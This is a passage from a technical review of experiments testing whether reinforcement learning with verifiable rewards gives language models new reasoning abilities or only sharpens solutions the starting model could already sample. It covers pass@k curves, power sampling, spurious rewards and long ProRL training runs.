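If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it might do so by a different method from the one the RL-trained model uses. To find out whether RL had introduced new reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity. For an answer of T tokens it is

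PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that on average it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss at every token.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL-trained version. They then used the base model to compute the perplexity of every answer. The perplexities of the RL-trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which means the base model tends to write answers like these. They conclude that the base model's distribution already contained the RL-trained model's answers.

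The result is good evidence that RL did not teach the model an unfamiliar way of writing out solutions, at least on those two problems. It is much weaker evidence that the base model would reach the same solutions at a realistic rate, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model takes once in 10,000 attempts, and everything else is routine. The rare step makes the solution 10,000 times less likely to be sampled but raises its perplexity by less than 1%.

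Wu and colleagues also applied the measure to a more telling case, problems that only the RL-trained model solved. Their main example was ProRL-1.5B, which had unusually long RL training. On three olympiad problems that it solved and its starting model did not, its answers had a perplexity of 1.32 under ProRL and 1.52 under the starting model. They read this modest gap as a sign that RL had amplified answers from the starting model's low-probability regions. Yet for a 1,000-token answer, the gap makes the exact text about 10^61 times less likely under the starting model. This doesn't prove that the solution was out of reach, because the starting model could write the same solution in many other ways, and measuring how often it does so requires sampling from it.

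### Different algorithms and settings

To test whether a poor algorithm explained the results, Yue and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 2,000 problems with each of six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). Each step used 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 1 and no KL penalty.

The study compared the algorithms by their sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean that the trained model solves as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256. On the test problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, while the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8% with ReMax to 28.1% with RLOO, leaving gaps of about 41 to 45 points. DAPO did best on the training problems but needed three to six times as many samples per batch.

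The small differences suggest that the choice among these algorithms matters little. The large gap also means that perfect redistribution alone could more than double the trained models' accuracy. But the gap is defined by treating the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling, so it can't be evidence that the ceiling exists.

The trained models' own pass@256 scores provide evidence on that point, and they show a milder effect than the headline finding. On the test problems, the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model. On MATH500, all six exceeded it, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The GRPO model in this comparison is the 150-step model from the table above. At that stage, RL had more than doubled single-attempt accuracy and left coverage almost unchanged, as expected if RL redistributes probability over existing solutions. Coverage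 narrowed clearly with longer training.

Yue and colleagues also varied three settings that might have held RL back:

- **Rollouts per prompt.** Raising the number from eight to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The larger groups cost more computation, so this run stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged.
- **KL penalty.** Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. At this strength, the penalty did not preserve the base model's coverage.
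- **Temperature.** Because RL makes a model's output less varied, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On the competition set AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

The temperature test rules out the simplest explanation of the crossing curves, that the RL-trained model retains the lost solutions and would produce them at a higher sampling temperature. But changing the temperature affects every token choice at once and can't restore the particular choices that training made unlikely.

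### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues did a larger count. In earlier versions of their paper, they wrote that RLVR cannot discover reasoning patterns outside the starting model's effective reach. In the latest revision, which includes the reweighting calculation described earlier, they are more careful and say that whether a model can reach a solution depends on how many samples one draws.

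Each question falls into one of four groups. A question is preserved if both models solve it at least once within the sampling budget, gained if only the RL-trained model does, lost if only the starting model does, and never solved if neither does. The budget in mathematics was 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question for most models. It was 1,024 or 2,048 in most other subjects, which included science, programming and factual recall.

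| Model after RL | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then nearly half the time, one of two separate runs of 8,192 samples will solve it and the other won't. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses. It could explain the smaller differences for Phi-4-reasoning-plus (16 gains, 23 losses) and OLMo-2 (83 gains, 104 losses).

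The totals also depend on how many questions the starting model had left unsolved. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. RL lost 175 (6.8%) of the first group and gained 48 (5.7%) of the second, so the rates are much closer than the counts. In mathematics alone, it lost 62 of 1,411 and gained 9 of 136, so the rate of gain was higher than the rate of loss. For OLMo-2, both rates were about 12%. The comparison is rough, because some questions that neither model solved may have no answer that the verifier would accept. RL still reduced the number of questions solved. But benchmarks on which the starting model nearly always succeeds given enough attempts, such as MATH500, where it solved 498 of 500 questions, leave almost no room to detect new solutions.

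Wu and colleagues also measured the entropy of each model's final answers, ignoring the reasoning before them, using 32 samples per question on five mathematics benchmarks. Entropy was lower after RL in every comparison. For an earlier version of ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Some of the fall is inevitable, since a model that gives the right answer more often will vary its answers less. More surprisingly, ProRL's entropy per token rose, so its wording became less predictable even though its final answers varied less.

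### Puzzles with up to 16,384 attempts

The most detailed curves come from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated puzzles. ProRL's training had included puzzles from this library. Wu and colleagues focused on tasks that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the starting model, and drew up to 16,384 answers per puzzle.

| Task | One attempt: starting model / ProRL | Largest budget | At that budget: starting model / ProRL |
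|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% / 96% | 2,048 | 100% / 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| ARC-1D | 1% / 4% | 2,048 | 57% / 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 35% / 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |

In graph colouring, the model must assign colours to points so that no two linked points share a colour. On the hard version, ProRL solves 96% of the puzzles at the first attempt and the starting model solves 12%, but both solve all of them with 2,048 attempts. RL greatly reduced the number of attempts needed but didn't make any new puzzles solvable. On family relationships and leg counting, RL reduced the share of problems the model could solve with many attempts. In leg counting, ProRL solves 30% with two attempts and no more with 1,024, while the starting model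 improves slowly and overtakes it.

ProRL is still ahead at the largest budget on three tasks, but they are not equally strong evidence. In graph colouring with 20 vertices, the starting model solved only 41% of the puzzles in 1,024 attempts, so at that budget ProRL's success on most of them counts as discovery. But the starting model reached 90% at 4,096 attempts and was still improving. On ARC-1D, which asks for the rule that transforms one row of digits into another, ProRL's lead shrank from 30 percentage points at 32 attempts to 11 at 2,048. On Boxnet, a planning task, its lead grew from 7 points at one attempt to nearly 15 at 16,384. Of the three leads, Boxnet's therefore seems the least likely to disappear soon with more sampling.

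Wu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about these gains. The starting model may perform each part of a task fairly well but rarely get all the parts right together, in which case rewarding complete solutions would improve the coordination. Or it may find the answer but write it in a form that the verifier rejects. To reduce the second problem, they rewrote prompts and loosened how they extracted answers, for example by inserting spaces between digits in ARC-1D. The advantages in the table remained after these corrections, though the corrections can't catch every formatting error.

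### Learning from other models' answers

If RL is limited to solutions a model can already sample, training on solutions from another source should still be able to add new ones. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its RL-trained version Oat-Zero, and a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, including large k, where the benefit of RL disappeared. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

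The contrast shows that the small model could learn to solve more problems, so its size did not set the limit on its RL-trained version. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale RL. If that RL contributed to the patterns its student acquired, the student's wider coverage comes partly from RL on a different model.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with the RL algorithm DAPO. On a single attempt, DAPO scored higher on MATH500 (85.0% against 78.2%) and Minerva (40.8% against 36.0%). By 16 attempts, supervised fine-tuning was ahead on both, and at 256 attempts it led by 99.0% to 95.2% on MATH500 and by 66.9% to 55.2% on Minerva. AIME 2024 and 2025, with 30 questions each, showed no consistent winner. DAPO solved one more question on the first and two fewer on the second.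 Across all five benchmarks, the fine-tuned model solved 755 of 872 questions within 256 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 700. These figures compare the two trained models only with each other, so the difference could arise because fine-tuning adds solutions, because RL removes them, or both.

Distillation also makes the counts of gained and lost questions harder to interpret. ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the 7-billion-parameter models in the table started from a larger model of the same kind. Wu and colleagues call these starting models "base models", but their wide coverage at thousands of samples includes whatever they learned from DeepSeek-R1.

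The count of 48 gained and 175 lost therefore measures what a further round of RL did to a model that already reasoned at length. It is weak evidence for the stronger claim that pretraining had supplied the solutions. It may also understate what RL can add to a model that begins with less, since distillation had already produced many of the easier gains. The mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues avoid this problem because they start from true base models, and the curves cross there too. But those experiments used at most 1,024 samples per problem, fewer than the 8,192 that Wu and colleagues drew from ProRL and its distilled starting model.

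## Gains without training or with uninformative rewards

Besides citing the pass@k comparisons of Yue and colleagues, supporters of the redistribution view argue that a model that improves a great deal without accurate feedback on which answers are right must already have had most of what it needed. Some researchers change how they sample from the model without training it, and others run RL with random or wrong rewards.

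### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how a model draws its answers. Their target is the power distribution, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y | x)^α.

With α set to 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no verifier. In the earlier formula for the KL-regularised optimum, setting the reward to the model's own log-probability, log π₀(y | x), gives π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Sampling with α = 4 therefore matches ideal RL with β = 1/3 and this reward, which favours answers that were already likely.

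Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes "ab" 40% of the time and "ba" and "bb" 30% of the time each. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token is usually b, because b begins most answers, and "ab" appears only 16% of the time. The power distribution with exponent 4 sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, so "ab" appears 61% of the time. Power sampling can thus favour a less common step that leads to one very likely continuation.

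Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because normalising it would mean summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, an algorithm that needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

1. Draft the next 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on.
3. Replace the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min(1, [π₀(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [π₀(y)^α · q(y′ | y)]), where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y.
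4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the answer is complete.

Because it repeatedly rewrites its answer, the algorithm generates about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of T tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average answer had 679 tokens, so the factor was 8.84. At the same settings, the factor for a 6,500-token answer would be about 85. Later papers propose approximations meant to take less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reweights and resamples several candidates instead of rewriting one repeatedly, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting where the next token is uncertain.

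Karan and Du compared single-answer accuracy with that of models trained with GRPO on MATH problems. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
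| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by about 25 points, compared with 29 for GRPO. Low temperature alone added 19 points, two thirds of the apparent gain from RL. The programming results are weaker evidence about the limits of RL, because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. The Phi comparison is weaker still, because GRPO barely changed that model's mathematics score and made it worse at programming.

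Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. So the two methods change the distribution differently, even where their single-attempt scores are close. GRPO's answers clustered tightly where the base model's likelihood was highest, while power sampling's were more spread out.

### The same method on harder problems

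Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much smaller gains from power sampling with newer models. On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. Their baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's results.

On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and 23.1% after RL. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding, while RL reached 22.9%. Each set has only 30 problems, but Qwen3-8B-Base showed no gain either. Power sampling left 22.4% of AIME answers unfinished, without a final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling. Ten rewrites per block may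 be too few for long solutions, so the poor results could come from the approximation rather than the power distribution itself.

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write solutions, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL-trained model scored 19.3%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

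The word "Alright" contains no mathematics, so about a third of the RL gain was available without teaching the model any. The remaining substitutions are harder to interpret. In an average answer of 6,217 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens. At each of these positions, the base model's most likely token differs from the borrowed one, so the borrowed token has a probability of at most one half. The base model would therefore sample all 250 borrowed tokens less than once in 10^75 attempts. As with perplexity, this doesn't mean the base model can't reach the solution, but it does mean that changing a small share of tokens can greatly change the distribution over answers.

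When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagreed, accuracy was 14.7%. Sharpening the base model's distribution at those positions was therefore not enough, and most of the later gain depended on choices learned through RL.

### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH500 before training.

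| Training signal | Which answers earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| One example | Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 points |
| Wrong answers | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 points |
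| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

Some of these rewards are more informative than they sound. The wrong answers were the starting model's majority answers, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the truth, so the reward favoured largely sound reasoning. It also favoured answers that the checking program could find and read. The random reward is the cleanest test because it does not depend on what the model wrote.

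Random rewards should have no average effect under plain GRPO, since subtracting the group mean makes increases and decreases in probability cancel. Clipping can stop them from cancelling. With a clipping limit of 20%, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that starts at a probability of 1%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit, so clipping never limits its increases. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping can amplify behaviour that was already common before RL. When they removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared over 650 steps, although individual runs drifted up or down by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing entropy.

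One-example RL differs because its reward is correct. Shao and colleagues tested this method, which another team had introduced, alongside their own rewards. It produced a gain of 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 from the full training set. A single problem can't contain the methods needed for 500 others, so this suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on new mathematical content. The model may still have learned something, because repeated attempts at one problem give practice in algebra and in finishing a solution, and the verifier shows which attempts worked.

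### Why the effect appears mainly in Qwen models

Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Both OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Training on one example also worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on other models.

Shao and colleagues looked most closely at one explanation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code and predicting the output itself, as it had no way to run the code. It did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. RL with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the training signals, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain.

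The habit of writing code can be triggered without RL. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but was about half as accurate with code as without it, so amplifying its most common behaviour would not improve its accuracy.

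With correct rewards, code use rose early in training but later fell as the model became more accurate at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues took this later improvement as a sign of real learning. When they withheld the reward from every answer containing Python, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for correct answers still did. Random and correct rewards can therefore lead to similar scores through different changes in how the model solves problems.

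### Contamination and answer format

Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems during pretraining. The AIME results give some support to this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two years is suggestive at best.

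*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to contamination and tests random, inverted and wrong rewards like those Shao and colleagues used. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such rewards activate memorised answers, and looks for the layers responsible. But its tests treat questions that went from wrong to right during RL as leaked, which assumes much of what it needs to prove. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which memorised answers alone can't explain. But the model stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories, so it may have depended on familiar types of question.

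If the model did memorise answers, RL still redistributed probability towards answers it already contained. But the gain would then be evidence about recall, and would provide little evidence about whether RL can teach reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

Measuring the starting model poorly can also create apparent gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study. Most of the papers reported scores for the starting model well below those in official or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the RL-trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues attribute the differences to prompts, temperature, length limits and how a program extracts the final answer, all of which a researcher can change without training.

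Qwen2.5-Math-7B is especially sensitive to the choice of prompt and temperature. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH500 from an irrelevant prompt. Karan and Du raised the model's score from 49.6% to 69.0% by using a low temperature, and Shao and colleagues raised it from 49.4% to 70.8% by training with random rewards. Since a temperature setting can raise the score about as much as 300 steps of RL, the size of an RL gain on this model is a poor guide to how much the model learned.

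### Patterns from pretraining

For most open models, only the developer knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* (2025) by pretraining their own models on known mixtures of open datasets. RL then moved each model towards one dominant output pattern from its mixture. This is more direct evidence of amplification than the Qwen results because the source of the pattern is known.

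Reflection is a less clear-cut case. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found base models checking their steps and going back to try another approach, and one that concluded that training mainly teaches a model when to do so. Models trained with RL often do these things, which can look like a new ability. In Zhang and colleagues' own AIME samples, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote "Wait" 0.3 times per answer and its RL-trained version 5.7 times. The trained model's answers were longer, but even allowing for that, it used the word roughly ten times as often.

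Inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the RL-trained model's later choices. So the base model has the behaviour, but something else determines whether it helps. Whether learning when to backtrack counts as a new ability depends on the definition. It adds no new kind of step, but good timing could let a model reliably complete a solution that the base model almost never completes.

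### Evidence from inside the models

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for new features in a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one SAE on activations from every stage of RL and then froze it, so that they could follow the same features throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, RL most strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions.

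Du and colleagues then graded the answers both strictly, requiring a correct answer in the prescribed wrapper, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. A short RL run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations, without any training, gave 19.2% strict accuracy and 33.3% lenient accuracy. Most of the increase in reward therefore came from the model learning to present answers it could already find in the required format.

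Worked examples in the prompt can reproduce some of the gain from RL without any training, but how much depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without them. On MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far short of the RL-trained model's 61.4%.

The study's most direct test of redistribution used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of its samples were correct. But they required only one greedy failure before RL, so the test mostly selected problems that the starting model already solved fairly often.

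Longer training gave a different result. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's progress had levelled off because the schedule kept lowering the learning rate. Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, and lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. They call this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning, since lenient grading largely removes the effect of format. The reported rates fit a test of 120 problems, on which the gain would be 13. The 29-problem test used a different model, so it doesn't show whether the starting model would have solved those extra problems within 64 samples.

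Du and colleagues also found features that supported arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them to be active in the starting model added only about 6 points, while RL added about 34. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the starting model. A feature can therefore exist before RL even if the model cannot yet use it to solve a problem.

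Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They planted arithmetic errors in correct GSM8K solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to detect them. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a flawed solution above a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one type of error, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all checkpoints, a range smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token, but hardly at all during the reasoning.

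Over the same training, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The rise in coverage can't show whether RL taught new solutions or redistributed probability over existing ones, though Bangera and Gupta say it proves "the knowledge was already there". On the test described in *KARL*, a rise at every k would count as a sign of new capabilities. But redistribution could also produce such a rise, because 256 samples miss many rare solutions. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.2% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts goes from 40% to 92%.

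The better evidence for prior knowledge is the starting pass@256 of 94.5%, which shows that the early model could already solve most of the problems. But that checkpoint had completed 200 steps of RL, and Bangera and Gupta measured no model from before RL began. The test covered only 128 problems, and coverage rose by three, which could be chance. The stable probes show that the model's encoding of certain planted errors barely changed, but they don't test whether it learned to choose a better plan or to carry out a familiar step more reliably.

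### How far the argument extends

Experiments with random rewards show that some large gains need no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to training at the scale of open-source projects. Extending it to every RL gain would require showing that correct rewards add nothing further, but several of these experiments suggest that they add something. Only correct rewards gave the OLMo models substantial gains, and RL nearly doubled Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME, where power sampling brought no consistent improvement.

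A gain that depends on correct rewards doesn't necessarily reflect a new solution either. If a model can already work in code or in words, as OLMo2-7B-SFT can, the verifier's rewards may only reinforce whichever is more accurate. Accuracy could then rise substantially even though the model had sampled every successful method before training. To show that training taught a new solution, researchers also have to check that a suitable prompt or more lenient grading would not fix the starting model's failures.

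## Evidence for discovery on tasks the starting model fails

Supporters of the discovery view accept that many RL runs mainly redistribute probability, but argue that those runs were too short and used problems of a kind the starting model already knew well. Wu and colleagues summarise the second point by saying that base models overtake their RL-trained versions only in specialised domains that earlier training had covered well, and that RL can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. Both criticisms apply to the longest controlled run by Yue and colleagues, which lasted 450 steps and used a base model that could already solve 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts. On this view, a fairer test is a much longer run, or a task that the starting model almost never solves.

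### Longer training on more kinds of problems

The best-known long training run is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025). *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes one model in the ProRL series, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training set had about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles from Reasoning Gym and 10,000 instruction-following tasks. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

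Long runs tend to stall because entropy falls and the rollouts become too similar to learn from. To slow this, the team sampled at temperature 1.2, loosened the clipping limit on increases in probability, and dropped prompts on which all the rollouts succeeded or all failed. They also kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001. Even a penalty this weak could hold training back, because it grew as the model moved away from the reference model and came to dominate the updates. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with the current one and reset the optimiser. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of competitive programming problems fell sharply.

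In *Scaling Up RL*, single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 25.1 in science. The average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, but part of that gain came from learning the answer format. The starting model kept putting its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On the harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress even after long training. The paper attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggests adding more fine-tuning data.

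The evidence on coverage is mixed. In the re-test by Wu and colleagues, ProRL kept its lead over the starting model on only a few puzzle tasks when both were allowed many attempts. On AIME 2024, an earlier ProRL version solved 83.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while the starting model solved 93.3%. Although 39 of the 48 questions that only the later version solved were outside mathematics, as the discovery view would predict, the starting model had also left far more questions unsolved there. The later version solved a slightly smaller share of those than of the unsolved mathematics questions.

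In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 steps, using either the usual 16 rollouts per prompt or 512.

| Further training | Time | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts per prompt | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 steps, 512 rollouts per prompt | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
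| 191 steps, 512 rollouts per prompt | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The larger groups restarted progress, but the gains were at most 2.2 points. These were gains in single-attempt scores, which don't show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before. On a few benchmarks neither method improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

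### Wider coverage after a short run

Accuracy on Boxnet, the planning task on which ProRL's lead held up best, also improved in a much shorter run that included no puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Its accuracy on Boxnet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024 attempts. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained the same way, also solved more Boxnet puzzles within 1,024 attempts, although its single-attempt accuracy fell.

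On mathematics, the result was usually the reverse, with higher accuracy on one attempt but lower coverage at 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large gains in coverage generally appear where the starting model's coverage is low. This supports the discovery view's claim about familiar domains but not its other claim, since 200 training steps were enough.

The size of the starting model may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the RL-trained model's pass@k curve on AIME crossed its base model's at 7 billion parameters but stayed above it throughout at 32 billion. However, the paper also reports that RL on other subjects could improve mathematics scores, and interprets this as a sign that the mathematics gains largely exploited what the base model already had.

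Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for wider coverage. They divide answering a problem into two stages, picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Training on one set of problems changes how often the model picks each strategy on others. Suppose only one strategy solves a puzzle, and the starting model picks it once in 10,000 attempts. The model then has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle within 1,024 attempts. If training on mathematics makes it pick that strategy once in 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the puzzle within 1,024, even though the starting model already used the strategy occasionally.

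To test whether RL changes a model's strategies, Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both the base model and the RL-trained model, and had a language model label the strategy in each answer. The RL-trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy was new, since a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from all 16 samples 44% of the time. A second batch of base model answers would also have contained some strategies missing from the first.

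### A puzzle language that no model had seen

ProRL's broad mix of tasks makes it hard to tell which part of the training produced a gain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a benchmark of computer-generated programming problems in narrow families. Its main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. One kind of instruction in the game's programs removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the next instruction. The other kind adds a colour at the end.

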